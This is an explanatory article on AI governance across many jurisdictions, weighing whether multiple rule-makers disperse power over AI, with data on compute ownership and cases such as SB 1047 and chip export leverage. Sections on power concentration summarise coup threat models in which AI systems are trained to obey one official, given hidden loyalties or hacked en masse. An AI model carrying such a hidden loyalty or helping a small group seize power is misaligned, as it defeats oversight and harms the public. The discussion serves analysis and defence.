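# Governing AI through many jurisdictions: effects on the concentration of power, coordination, security and cost

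## What does it mean to govern AI through many jurisdictions?

AI governance is the laws, standards and looser norms by which societies steer how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). No world authority oversees it. The European Union, national governments, American states, Chinese cities and, on a small scale, special economic zones all write rules. A jurisdiction is a territory whose authority can make and enforce its own rules, and a company that sells an AI system around the world has to deal with dozens of them.

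Some people think that having many rule-makers keeps power over AI from gathering in a few hands. Others think it mostly produces conflicting rules, with gaps that powerful companies can use. Political scientists had a similar argument about American suburbs some sixty years ago, and part of the vocabulary of the AI debate comes from that argument.

### Polycentric and fragmented governance

In the 1950s, American metropolitan areas had many overlapping governments, including cities, counties, water districts and state agencies. Reformers thought the overlap was harmful and wanted to merge them into one large government. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called this large government "Gargantua" and doubted that it would do better. They proposed calling the existing arrangement polycentric, meaning that it had many formally independent centres of decision. They treated whether those centres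 also formed a working system as a question of fact, which depends on whether the centres take each other into account when they compete, whether they sign contracts and run things jointly, and whether they have somewhere to take their disputes.

Ostrom and colleagues drew their cases from around Los Angeles. Lakewood, a city founded in 1954, bought its municipal services from the county, which even set a price for one police car on continuous patrol. Pasadena suffered badly from smog, but no single city could control the whole region's air, so the job moved up to county districts and then increasingly to the state of California. They concluded that a jurisdiction's boundaries have to contain whatever it is trying to control. This requirement is difficult to meet for AI, because a model that a company trains in one country can soon be in use in a hundred others.

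Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, went back over the idea and listed what has to hold for a polycentric system to perform well:

- the units of government match the scale of the problems they deal with;
- they cooperate where joint work benefits all of them;
- they have some way to settle conflicts among themselves.

He also conceded that the 1961 article had seriously neglected the general system of rules within which the independent units act. So a polycentric order does need common rules, but no single office has the last word on everything. Ostrom defined the opposite, a monocentric system, as one in which a single office or decision structure holds an ultimate monopoly on making, enforcing and changing the law. He argued that a metropolitan area could be polycentric so long as no single set of decision-makers came to dominate all the others. On that definition, a country with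 fifty legislatures stops being polycentric if one office or company gets effective control of them all.

Most of the evidence came from Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues, who compared police departments serving similar neighbourhoods. They never found a large department that did better than the small ones in direct services to citizens, though a few large producers worked better for crime laboratories and radio communication. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), Ostrom applied the idea to climate change. She argued that cities, states and countries should start cutting greenhouse gases without waiting for a world treaty, because much of the benefit is local and people can learn from trying different policies. She still considered global efforts a necessary part of the long-term solution, and she recognised that her proposal would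 have to address several risks. Emissions could move to places with laxer rules, policies could contradict each other, and participants could game the system or benefit from others' cuts without making their own.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI. The police studies show that having many authorities does not have to mean chaos. But a police patrol mostly benefits the streets it drives through, and nobody has shown that the result holds for a technology whose harms may fall far from the authority that allowed them.

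Fragmented governance is the failure case, in which many centres of decision make rules that overlap, conflict or leave gaps because nobody coordinates them. A polycentric system can contain the same authorities as a fragmented one; the difference is in how those authorities relate to each other. *Is Global Governance Fragmented, Polycentric, or Complex?* (2020) therefore proposes treating governance systems as networks and measuring those relations.

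Two publications describe nearly the same set of AI authorities, one as polycentric and the other as fragmented. Urs Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* lists the EU's AI Act, China's rules on generative AI, American federal, state and city measures, and softer guidance from countries such as Japan and Singapore, and calls the result polycentric. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* lists the EU, China, American states and dozens of other nations, and calls their rules incompatible.

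Facts support each description. Gasser points to contacts between the rule-makers: members of the US Congress have talked with one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, the American standards institute NIST has worked with the OECD on a catalogue of AI tools and metrics, and EU and US officials have drafted a common terminology. The Council on Foreign Relations piece considers a company that has to deploy a product in hospitals and banks under all these laws. A common terminology doesn't help such a company much.

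By Vincent Ostrom's conditions, AI governance seems, as a first description, polycentric within the United States and within the EU but closer to fragmented internationally. Inside each, levels of government share constitutional rules, and courts can settle conflicts between them. Washington, Brussels and Beijing cooperate to some extent and copy much from one another, but no court has general authority over their AI rules. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) summarises research that fits this description. The researchers coded more than a hundred institutions that deal with AI internationally and found no hierarchy among them, a heavy concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Matthijs Maas's 600-page book on the architectures of global AI governance, notes that the book never mentions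 an architect.

Writers disagree on whether AI governance should be centralised. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) set out considerations on both sides and discuss early proposals for a single international AI organisation. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests that a networked arrangement may suit the problem better than a single point of control.

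### Three kinds of concentration

"Concentration of AI power" can mean at least three things, and much of the debate goes wrong because people switch between them.

Market concentration means a few companies control so much of the supply of chips, computing capacity or the best models that everyone else depends on them. Concentration within a state means a small group, usually officials but possibly company executives, uses AI to escape the elections, courts and colleagues that now restrain it. Concentration among countries means one or two countries have AI capabilities that the rest lack and cannot soon acquire.

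Concentration of power within a state is the least familiar of these. Anyone who wants to seize a government today needs many people to go along, including soldiers who obey and civil servants who keep working. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how AI could remove that need. If militaries come to rely on AI systems, someone could train those systems to obey one official rather than the law, give them a hidden loyalty to a small group, or hack many of them at once. AI could also concentrate power more slowly, through the economy. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who work and pay taxes, but that reason weakens if AI companies come to supply most of the revenue.

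None of this has happened, and 80,000 Hours gives reasons why it might not: the number of frontier companies could grow, competition could keep good models available to everyone, and runaway progress from AI that improves AI might never start or might fizzle out. The nearest evidence that it could happen comes from historical coups.

The three kinds of concentration often reinforce each other, and a remedy for one can make another worse. 80,000 Hours gives a hypothetical example. An American company makes a breakthrough, and the US government fears that China will catch up, so it puts all American AI development under one classified council of officials and executives. The company takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. Within a few years its executives are quietly steering national policy. The government's attempt to prevent concentration abroad has concentrated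 power at home and made one company dominant.

*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, distinguishes how much direct control a state has over AI from how widely private power is spread, and examines how the two interact. A state can watch a few large firms more easily than hundreds of small ones, but those large firms are also better placed to capture the state. Where the state controls its firms so tightly that they carry out its policy, as in CERRE's account of China, the number of firms no longer matters much, because the state holds the power either way.

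So who fears what? Very roughly:

- People who favour many jurisdictions tend to fear concentration within a state, since a single rule-maker for AI is a single thing to capture. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) makes such a case from the American federal tradition. Overlapping centres of authority provide redundancy, it argues, and societies need to coordinate mainly on a few matters, one of which is the prevention of catastrophic concentrations of power.
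- People who favour fewer and stronger rule-makers more often start from market concentration. They expect a company with global reach to ignore a small authority, or to play one off against another.
- Concentration among countries troubles governments above all, and it pushes them in different directions. By CERRE's account the Trump administration has extended federal influence over the whole chain of AI technology in the name of winning the race with China, while middle-sized countries, which see most private AI power in foreign hands, want common international rules.

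The sorting is rough because many people hold more than one of these fears. But it explains why the two sides sometimes seem to talk past each other, because a reply to the fear of monopoly does not answer the fear of a coup.

### Who holds chips, compute and models

Power over AI is more concentrated at some stages of production than at others. The best public numbers are for compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, measures compute in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The companies do not publish exact numbers, so Epoch AI estimates them from company filings, analysts' reports and known purchases.

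Few companies design AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei account for the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. It puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 3.1 to 4.5 million, which is about a fifth of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Nvidia depends on a few buyers. Its top four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to disclosures that Epoch AI cites.

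Chip manufacturing is a separate stage with its own bottlenecks. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design chips but rely on outside factories to make them, mainly TSMC's in Taiwan. Much of the memory that sits beside the processor comes from South Korea. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) records that Samsung and SK Hynix, both based there, supply AI systems. These two mid-sized jurisdictions therefore have leverage over the supply chain out of proportion to their size.

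Concentration has been rising at the data-centre stage. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google held roughly a quarter.

Ownership by country is harder to determine. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that most estimates put about half of the world's data-centre capacity in the United States, with a substantial share of the rest in China. That figure covers all data centres, including those that host websites and databases, so it is only a rough guide to AI capacity. A country also does not necessarily control the data centres on its territory. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* lists cloud sites in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, India and South Korea, and the operators that appear in more than one of these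 countries are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which make some of the best-known frontier models (the most capable general ones), together probably had the use of fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation. That is one Epoch AI researcher's best guess, and the total in operation is lower than the 20 million sold because new chips take some months to install. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are part of companies that own very large numbers of chips, though DeepMind gets slightly under half of Google's.

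Some AI companies own the computers that others rent, and a regulator who treats them all as one group will miss this difference. A cloud company could, in principle, cut off a developer that rents its machines, and two of the big cloud companies compete with the developers they rent to.

Deployment, the stage at which organisations put models to use, involves far more organisations than any other stage. Banks use AI in credit decisions, and laboratories, hospitals and city governments use it for their own purposes. The Council on Foreign Relations piece predicts that most practical governance will develop at this stage. These users still get the best models through a handful of developers and cloud providers, so widespread use does not mean that control is widely shared.

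CERRE argues that policy debate overstates the concentration of private power. It grants that frontier models appear to come from a few mostly American firms, but says that the wider chain of technology is more fragmented and that models may become a commodity many firms can supply. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input, though CERRE asserts its academic independence. The argument may well be right about models, but according to Epoch AI's figures, ownership of compute became more concentrated over the two years to the end of 2025.

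### Who makes the rules, and whom they reach

The table gives the main rule-makers in late 2026. It follows CERRE's survey for the larger powers.

| Rule-maker | What it mainly does about AI | Who stands above it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Regulates risk through the AI Act; uses competition law and the Digital Markets Act against concentrated private power | Nobody, within the powers its members gave it |
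| US federal government | Promotes AI under the 2025 AI Action Plan and extends its influence over the whole technology chain | Nobody, within the Constitution |
| American states | Pass their own AI laws, most notably California and New York | Congress, which can displace state law |
| China and its local governments | Direct firms closely under national plans; local governments add their own support and rules | The central government, for the local ones |
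| Smaller countries (UK, Japan, Singapore, Canada and others) | Rely largely on guidelines and other soft law; favour common international rules | Nobody |
| Special zones | Offer different tax, trade or business rules inside a country | The national government that grants the zone |

Rules from these bodies affect companies in two ways, and much of the disagreement about governing AI through many jurisdictions depends on which way a person has in mind.

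A location rule binds whoever builds or trains within a territory, so a company can escape it by moving. In an example from the 1961 article on metropolitan government, a town makes its own factories pay to cut pollution while factories in the next town pay nothing. Each town then cites its neighbours' inaction to excuse its own. The AI equivalent would be a rule that requires a safety test before a large training run inside a state's borders. A developer that rents its computers might avoid such a rule without moving its staff, by renting a cluster elsewhere. Lawyers and economists use the term regulatory arbitrage for placing an activity where the rules suit it best.

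A market-access rule binds any company that sells or offers a service in a territory, wherever its offices or machines are. China's interim measures on generative AI, for example, as Gasser describes them, place everyone who develops or uses generative AI products to serve the public in China under government oversight. An American developer that trains its models in Texas can avoid them only by staying out of the Chinese market, and the larger the market, the more revenue it gives up. The same rule from a country of two million people has much less force, because a company may simply decline to sell there.

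Market-access rules apply to what a company offers to others, which weakens them as a check on the concentration of power within a state. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already deploy some models without releasing them to the public. Unless the law also covers internal use, a developer that keeps its most capable system for itself, or for one government client, has no obligations under these rules for that system in most of the world's markets. The jurisdiction where the system runs has the best claim to regulate it, and about half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States.

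The United States also faces the question of which level of government should write the rule. National law can displace state law, which is called preemption, in two ways. A national floor sets a minimum and lets stricter state laws stand, while a national ceiling forbids states to go further. In Vincent Ostrom's terms, a floor looks like the common framework that a polycentric system needs, while a ceiling removes the states as independent centres on the subjects it covers. CERRE describes the tension between federal policy and the states' AI laws as unresolved. Even a complete ceiling would leave American companies with many rule-makers, because Congress can displace California's law but not the market-access rules of the European Union or China.

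## Can many jurisdictions keep power over AI from concentrating?

Having many jurisdictions could keep power over AI dispersed in four ways. People and companies can leave a jurisdiction that treats them badly. A company that has captured one regulator still has to deal with the others. Regional governments can obstruct a national leader who tries to seize power. And when jurisdictions try different rules, a mistake in one government's rules does not apply everywhere.

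All four arguments are older than AI and depend on conditions that AI may change. They are also mostly about governments, but a handful of companies make the best models.

### Leaving a jurisdiction

The economist Charles Tiebout published the classic argument about exit in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). He imagined households choosing among many towns with different taxes and services. Each household moves to the town that suits it best, so a town with high taxes and poor services loses residents. Later writers applied this to power, arguing that a government has trouble mistreating people who can leave.

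In his model, Tiebout explicitly assumed that people move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and live on dividends, so that no job ties them to a place. He also assumed that one town's services don't affect other towns. AI breaks that last assumption, because moving out of a jurisdiction with lax rules doesn't protect anyone from the AI models that companies train there.

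Companies and leading researchers can change jurisdiction more easily than most people. A company can change its registered office for the price of some legal work, and it can send its next training run to any data centre with spare capacity, though a finished data centre is much harder to move. Leading researchers can usually find a country that will give them a visa. Most people stay in their country of birth; the United Nations estimated that about 304 million people, fewer than 4% of humanity, lived elsewhere in 2024.

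This gives companies most of the leverage. Wu's *Techno-Federalism* describes how AI start-ups threatened in 2024 to leave California for states with looser laws over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers above certain thresholds to test their models and build in a way to shut them down. The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly, in Wu's account, to stop businesses from moving. Newsom also called the bill too broad, so nobody can tell how much the threat mattered. Leaving would not have helped the start-ups much, because the bill was largely a market-access rule. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, pointed out that it covered companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters.

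Defenders of exit can reply that most people don't need to move to be protected, because a government that loses a few hundred people with scarce skills will treat everyone better to avoid losing more of them. This only works if the government needs those people, and it will need them less if AI companies come to pay most of the taxes. A government that still wants to keep them can close the border, as East Germany did in 1961.

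Being able to leave a jurisdiction does even less to reduce market concentration. Someone who moves from Ohio to Portugal will find much the same models on sale there. Customers who want to leave an AI company need a rival to switch to, and a second jurisdiction helps them only if it has one.

### Capturing one regulator or many

Suppose a company has a 50% chance of getting its way with any given regulator. If six regulators decide independently, its chance of getting its way with all of them is one half to the sixth power, or about 1.6%. This is the argument that many regulators are harder to capture than one, and it fails if the six do not decide independently.

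Jurisdictions often don't decide independently how to govern AI, for example when several of them use a text written by one company. Workday, a Californian company that sells software for hiring and managing staff, drafted a model AI bill. Wu reports that the bill's language appeared word for word in bills in California, Illinois, Rhode Island, Connecticut, New York and Washington. The legislators may have liked the text on its merits. It would have companies assess the risks of their systems, though Wu thinks that companies can often satisfy such requirements without changing anything important.

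Large companies can also lobby in many jurisdictions more easily than their critics can, since a consumer group with five employees can't work in every state capital at once. When a New Jersey senator introduced a bill to let people stop data brokers from harvesting their personal data, the industry promoted a weaker text based on Connecticut's law. TechNet, an association whose members include Apple, Google and Meta, lobbied against the original bill.

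Wu concludes that the technology industry now acts as a co-regulator alongside central and local government. Companies do this by lobbying, playing jurisdictions off against each other, and writing norms and model laws for governments to adopt. He sees something similar in China, where Beijing keeps overall control but local authorities have discretion in carrying out national policy, and firms make use of local protectionism and differences between places. His American evidence consists of individual cases, so it shows that a company can influence many legislatures at once, but not how often it succeeds.

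Defenders of the anti-capture argument have a good reply to this. A company that wants to avoid a market-access rule has to defeat it in every large market, while critics who want the rule need to win in only one. The company then has to obey the rule in that market or stop selling there.

Companies in a federation can get around this through preemption, because a single federal decision can override laws they failed to stop in any number of states. In August 2024, for example, the American Bankers Association and 21 state bankers' associations urged the US Treasury to preempt state AI laws that cover banking.

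US state governments have resisted federal attempts to stop them from regulating AI. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. Seventeen Republican governors objected in a letter, and the Senate removed it almost unanimously. The security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders recount this in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, published on Schneier on Security. They call the states the only effective policy lever against the concentration of power in AI companies, because Congress has done almost nothing. That seems too strong globally, since the European Union also regulates the same companies. The federal government tried again that December, when President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws within hours of the essay's publication.

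### Regional governments and a national seizure of power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a very small group could use AI to take over a state, even an established democracy. They worry about AI that obeys one leader, AI with a hidden loyalty, and insiders keeping exclusive access to systems that outdo humans at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and breaking into computers. Each of these reduces the number of people whose cooperation the plotters need.

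Regional governments add people whose cooperation someone trying to concentrate power would still need. An American state has its own police and courts and runs elections, including those for national office. The president cannot appoint or dismiss its officials. In January 2021, President Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to find enough votes to reverse the state's presidential result. Raffensperger refused, and Trump had no power to replace him.

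The history of Weimar Germany suggests that dividing power among jurisdictions might not hold up against force. In July 1932, the state of Prussia contained well over half of Germany's population and had its own large police force. Chancellor Franz von Papen removed its government by emergency decree in a single day, with the army's support, and the Prussian ministers went to court instead of calling out their police. Six months later, Hermann Göring was in charge of those police. A state facing an automated army would be in a worse position, because it could not hope for soldiers who refuse to shoot.

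Regional governments can probably do more to delay a coup or refuse to cooperate with it than to defend against it. They can open a prosecution, shelter opponents, decline to certify an election or make it obvious that a coup is happening. These actions matter as long as the plotters need the public to accept the result.

Even that depends on where the regional governments get their AI. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that a hidden loyalty in one provider's AI can't affect every system. A federation might do this without planning to, if each state buys its own AI. But if fifty state police forces all buy from the same developer, someone at that developer could compromise all fifty at once, despite the states' political independence.

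Another worry is that regional governments may help someone seize power. Grumbach (2023), in *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding*, measured how democratic the American states were from 2000 to 2018. He combined 51 indicators, such as waiting times at polling places, the partisan bias of electoral districts and rules on whether people with criminal convictions may vote, into one score for each state and year. He then compared changes in scores between states where party control changed and other states. Republican control of state government lowered a state's score by about half a standard deviation. Much of the drop came from redrawn districts and changes to election rules after the Republican gains of 2010.

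The result depends somewhat on the choice of indicators, and a reader who thinks strict voter identification protects elections would score some states differently. Grumbach answers that his main index measures only whether elections are free and fair and whether people can take part in them equally. *Economic consequences of democratic backsliding* (2025) describes a version of the index extended to 2023.

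In his tests, close competition between parties, polarised legislatures and changes in a state's racial make-up explained little, while national party coalitions seemed to explain much more. This weakens the idea that the fifty states are independent obstacles, because a president who tries to seize power will have allies running many of them. States also administer national elections, so a state government can skew the vote that decides who holds national power. In the past, state governments denied voting rights to Black citizens, and many scholars do not count the United States as a democracy before 1965, when the national government began to enforce those rights against the states.

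The argument for regional resistance still partly holds. Party control differs between states, so a national leader is unlikely to have the support of all of them at once, and states run by the opposition can still resist. Grumbach quotes another political scientist, Philip Rocco, who thinks democracy that is uneven across regions is better than regions that are all equally undemocratic, although the undemocratic ones damage the whole country. It would help to have both states that can refuse an unlawful order from Washington and national courts that can stop a state from rigging its own elections.

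### Trying different rules

In 1932 US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single courageous state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." For AI, the condition that other states face no risk matters more than the laboratory idea, which people usually quote.

Some AI rules can be tried in one jurisdiction without much risk to others. If Illinois regulates software that ranks job applicants and gets the rule wrong, most of the damage falls on employers and applicants in Illinois, and other states can learn from the mistake and choose a different rule. But if a jurisdiction gets its rules on training dangerous models wrong, it may expose everyone to harm, and others will learn little from the mistake until it is too late.

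Schneier on Security gives speed and closeness to residents as the states' main strengths, and expresses the hope that comparing state laws will produce a better national law. This requires states to learn from each other, which a finding by Grumbach makes doubtful. Grossmann's *Is democracy declining in the American states?* summarises the finding, which is that states copy electorally successful policies only from states that the same party controls. Policies that win elections also may not be the ones that work. China chooses policies to copy more deliberately. Local officials develop their own models and top-level decision-makers choose which ones to spread, according to the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, whom Wu quotes. This solves the copying problem, but it puts one authority in charge of the results, which people who fear concentration of power within a state want to avoid.

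However, experiments have a second benefit, even if legislatures learn nothing from each other. When jurisdictions have different rules, a government that accidentally creates a monopoly does less damage. If a national government worried about safety lets only two developers sell AI to hospitals, it creates a duopoly across the whole country. If only one state does this, hospitals elsewhere keep their other suppliers, and those suppliers stay in business.

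Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, is more pessimistic. He thinks AI markets tend towards concentration because of the cost of capital, the pull of data and talent, and rules that unintentionally favour large companies. Governments have responded with many uncoordinated laws, which in his view have produced regulatory arbitrage instead of wider control. This is an opinion article, and it offers no measurements to support the claim. It does identify a gap in the insurance argument, which is that different rules protect competition only while competitors remain.

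### Europe after Rome

The most ambitious case for dispersed power draws on European history. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe became rich and comparatively free because nobody managed to rebuild the Roman Empire. Rome at its height ruled roughly four-fifths of Europe's people, and no later state came close. Kings had to compete with one another and bargain at home with nobles, cities and the Church.

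Several of the mechanisms above appear in this history. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, well over a hundred thousand Protestants left, many of them skilled workers, and rival rulers in Prussia, England and the Netherlands took them in. When Portugal turned Columbus down, he tried Spain. The usual comparison is with China, where the Ming court ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s and no rival Chinese ruler could restart them.

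Fragmentation limited how much of Europe any one ruler could control, but its effect on rulers' power within their own countries was mixed. Rulers needed money for their wars, and in England and the Dutch Republic they had to bargain with representative assemblies to get it. In France and Prussia the same pressure helped kings build large armies and tax systems that left them stronger at home than before. Competition between states therefore doesn't reliably protect people from their own government, although it makes a government for the whole continent less likely.

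The wars were also part of the mechanism. The Thirty Years' War alone killed several million people in central Europe. European states also carried their rivalry overseas, and the people they conquered in the Americas, Africa and Asia had no share in the balance of power. Scheidel acknowledges this harm. Anyone who applies his thesis to AI should take it into account too, and ask what the equivalent of the wars would be.

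China is also a counterexample, because rivalry between states there produced a centralised empire. For more than two centuries before 221 BC, several large Chinese states competed much as European states later did. Their rulers built bigger armies and more effective bureaucracies, and eventually one state, Qin, conquered all the others.

Europe's balance of power lasted because no state could get far enough ahead to conquer the rest. Europe is a reasonable comparison if AI progress stays gradual and other countries can keep up, but Qin's conquest of the other Chinese states is a better one if AI that improves AI gives one country a sudden and lasting lead. We can't predict which will happen from the historical record, because the balances in it took centuries to form or collapse.

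### A few companies make the models

A rule about how hospitals may use a model does not change who can build one. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* discusses this problem, though it otherwise favours many centres of authority. In part, the essay criticises activists who want communities to own and govern small, specialised AI models in place of the big companies' systems. It asks who would pay for the computers, set the technical standards and settle disputes between communities. It also borrows Karl Marx's objection to the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon that changing who owns production does not decentralise it if the production process has to be centralised.

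In its essay, Cosmos Institute proposes leaving most governance to bodies that know their field and have limited authority. A medical licensing board can refuse to approve practices that rely on unsafe tools. An insurer can charge doctors more for malpractice cover if they ignore professional norms, and a purchasing officer can refuse to buy a tool. Cosmos Institute concedes that none of this undoes the concentration among the companies that build frontier models, and that the security of those models needs some coordination by states. But it expects the companies to behave better if they have to satisfy many separate bodies and cannot simply capture one regulator.

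A hospital can refuse a model only if it has another one to use or can manage without one. As AI becomes more useful, refusing becomes less credible unless there are several good suppliers. Professional bodies also have interests of their own, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the essay. Taxi drivers who declare self-driving cars unsafe may be thinking mainly of their jobs. Many jurisdictions can still influence price, safety and terms of use, but they can do nothing about a model that a company keeps for itself.

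In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) give reasons to expect more concentration. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning could not work because much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local, hard to put into words and quickly out of date. They ask what happens to this argument if AI can collect such knowledge and process it centrally.

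Their model can describe a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Whoever owns a café has something to fall back on if negotiations fail, and therefore has more reason to put effort into it. Two numbers matter:

- λ, at least 1, measures how much more a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés together.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the value of that effort that a manager could get without headquarters.

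The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. The part of a manager's incentive that depends on ownership is then λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. Headquarters' own incentive is always at least as strong when it is the owner. So central ownership is certain to produce more if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

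In Hayek's case, a manager cannot hand over her knowledge of the neighbourhood. Headquarters cannot use the café well without her, so it gains nothing by owning it, and local ownership produces more. AI changes this if it can turn her knowledge into data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to systems that already learn the habits of skilled workers from transcripts and eye-tracking. Once headquarters can obtain the manager's knowledge, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

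The second part of the model assumes that headquarters can keep track of only K of the N cafés. Central ownership is then certain to win if λ is greater than (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 cafés, α at 0.2 and a headquarters that can follow 20 of them, the threshold is about 6. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2, so a small gain from coordination would be enough to justify central control.

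The supporting evidence is suggestive and mostly older than today's AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies had software that told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Companies that invest heavily in information technology have tended to grow larger. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that these trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. They also list some forces that work against concentration: rare cases where humans still do better, delays in communication, and laws that keep decisions dispersed.

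The Cosmos Institute proposal gives two reasons for leaving decisions to many bodies. The first is that cancer doctors produce knowledge through their work that no central regulator can have. If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, AI will erode this reason over time. The model in their chapter doesn't address the second reason, which is that power should be answerable to more than one authority. A central authority that knows everything can still abuse its position. The case for many jurisdictions based on local knowledge will probably weaken, so its defenders may do better to argue from accountability.

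Merger control, one of the laws that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list, is also a partial answer to the production objection. Regulators in any large market can object to a merger between foreign companies that do business there, and one refusal may be enough to stop the deal. The European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001 after the American authorities had cleared it. In 2022 Nvidia gave up its attempt to buy the British chip designer Arm, after regulators in the United States had sued and those in Britain and the European Union had opened in-depth investigations. The anti-capture argument holds for merger control because the companies have to satisfy every major authority. But merger control only limits growth by purchase, so it doesn't stop a developer from pulling ahead by building better models and renting more chips.

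### Countries that control an indispensable input

Taiwan's chip factories give it leverage out of proportion to its size. The Netherlands has similar leverage one step earlier in the supply chain because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the most advanced chips. In principle, either government could temporarily stop frontier AI development in much larger countries by blocking these exports.

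In practice, the smaller countries in the chip supply chain have not been free to decide alone what to export. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, after pressure from Washington, which had leverage because the machines contain American components. So the supply chain gives several countries a veto over each other, and the larger ones can influence how the smaller ones use theirs. If Taiwan stopped exports altogether, it would also wreck an industry on which its own economy depends.

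A larger country can also try to move the indispensable factory. Wu records that the American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to attract chip manufacturing. By 2024 TSMC had received $6.6 billion for factories in Arizona, and South Korea's Samsung had received $6.4 billion for factories in Texas. Recipients had to cut ties with organisations that support AI development or chip manufacturing in China, and the Commerce Department could take back misused money. If enough production moves to Arizona, Taiwan will lose some of its leverage.

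Relying on this kind of leverage is awkward because the dispersal of power among countries then depends on the concentration of power in a market. The Netherlands has a veto because ASML has no competitor. If five companies in five countries sold the same machines, the market would be healthier, but the Dutch government would have much less influence.

### National AI programmes

A country without an indispensable product can try to build its own AI. Schneier on Security mentions Switzerland, France and Singapore as countries that invest in public models, and favors American governments doing the same. Swiss public universities trained their country's model, Apertus, on a national supercomputer and released it in 2025 for anyone to use.

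That supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips, so the programme makes Switzerland less dependent on foreign model companies but not, in the long run, on Nvidia or the United States. A government that uses a foreign company's model over the internet can lose access within hours, and the company can change the model without the government's consent. A government that runs its own model on its own machines avoids both risks, and its chips keep working even if relations with Nvidia or Washington deteriorate. After a few years, however, it needs new chips to keep up and has to buy them from the same company under the same American export rules.

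Adapting an existing open model costs less than training one from scratch, but it gives less independence. Singapore's SEA-LION project has built Southeast Asian language models on top of models that Google and Alibaba released. The project can keep using those models, but the two companies decide whether to release newer ones.

According to Lovén, open models without public computing power leave control with whoever owns the chips, while public computing power without open models leaves it with whoever decides who may use the computers. He also warns that national programmes have tended to favour a single domestic company through government purchasing, replacing a foreign monopoly with a domestic one. He thinks the policies can work together if the rules for public computers require open models and the two policies cannot be separated later.

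National programmes could concentrate power further within a state. A ruler who has to rent AI from a foreign company depends on a supplier that can refuse. A national model, run in national data centres by a loyal domestic supplier, removes that outside check. Independence may be worth that loss in a country with strong courts and a free press, but elsewhere a national programme would give the government the tools that Davidson and his co-authors worry about.

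Power over AI would be less concentrated among countries if more of them had their own models and those models were good enough to matter. But because the national programmes buy the same chips, they disperse control over how people use AI today much more than control over who can build the next generation.

### What each mechanism could work against

The four mechanisms work against different kinds of concentration, as do control of an indispensable input and national AI programmes. Merger control is the clearest example of many authorities restraining concentration in the market, while regional governments mainly help guard against a seizure of power within their own country. Concentration among countries depends more on who can make or withhold essential inputs than on how many jurisdictions write rules.

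| Mechanism | Market concentration | Concentration within a state | Concentration among countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | No; much the same companies sell everywhere | Weakly, while rulers need the people who could go | Little; most people and finished data centres stay where they are |
| Many regulators to capture | Yes, for mergers and for terms of sale in large markets | Somewhat, unless national law preempts the others | Little; a rule does not supply a missing capability |
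| Regional governments | No | Yes, mainly by delay, and only with fair elections and separate AI suppliers | No |
| Different rules | Somewhat, by stopping one bad rule from creating a monopoly everywhere | Somewhat, by limiting how far a bad rule spreads | Little |
| Control of an indispensable input | No; the leverage comes from a monopoly | No | Yes, until others can make the input |
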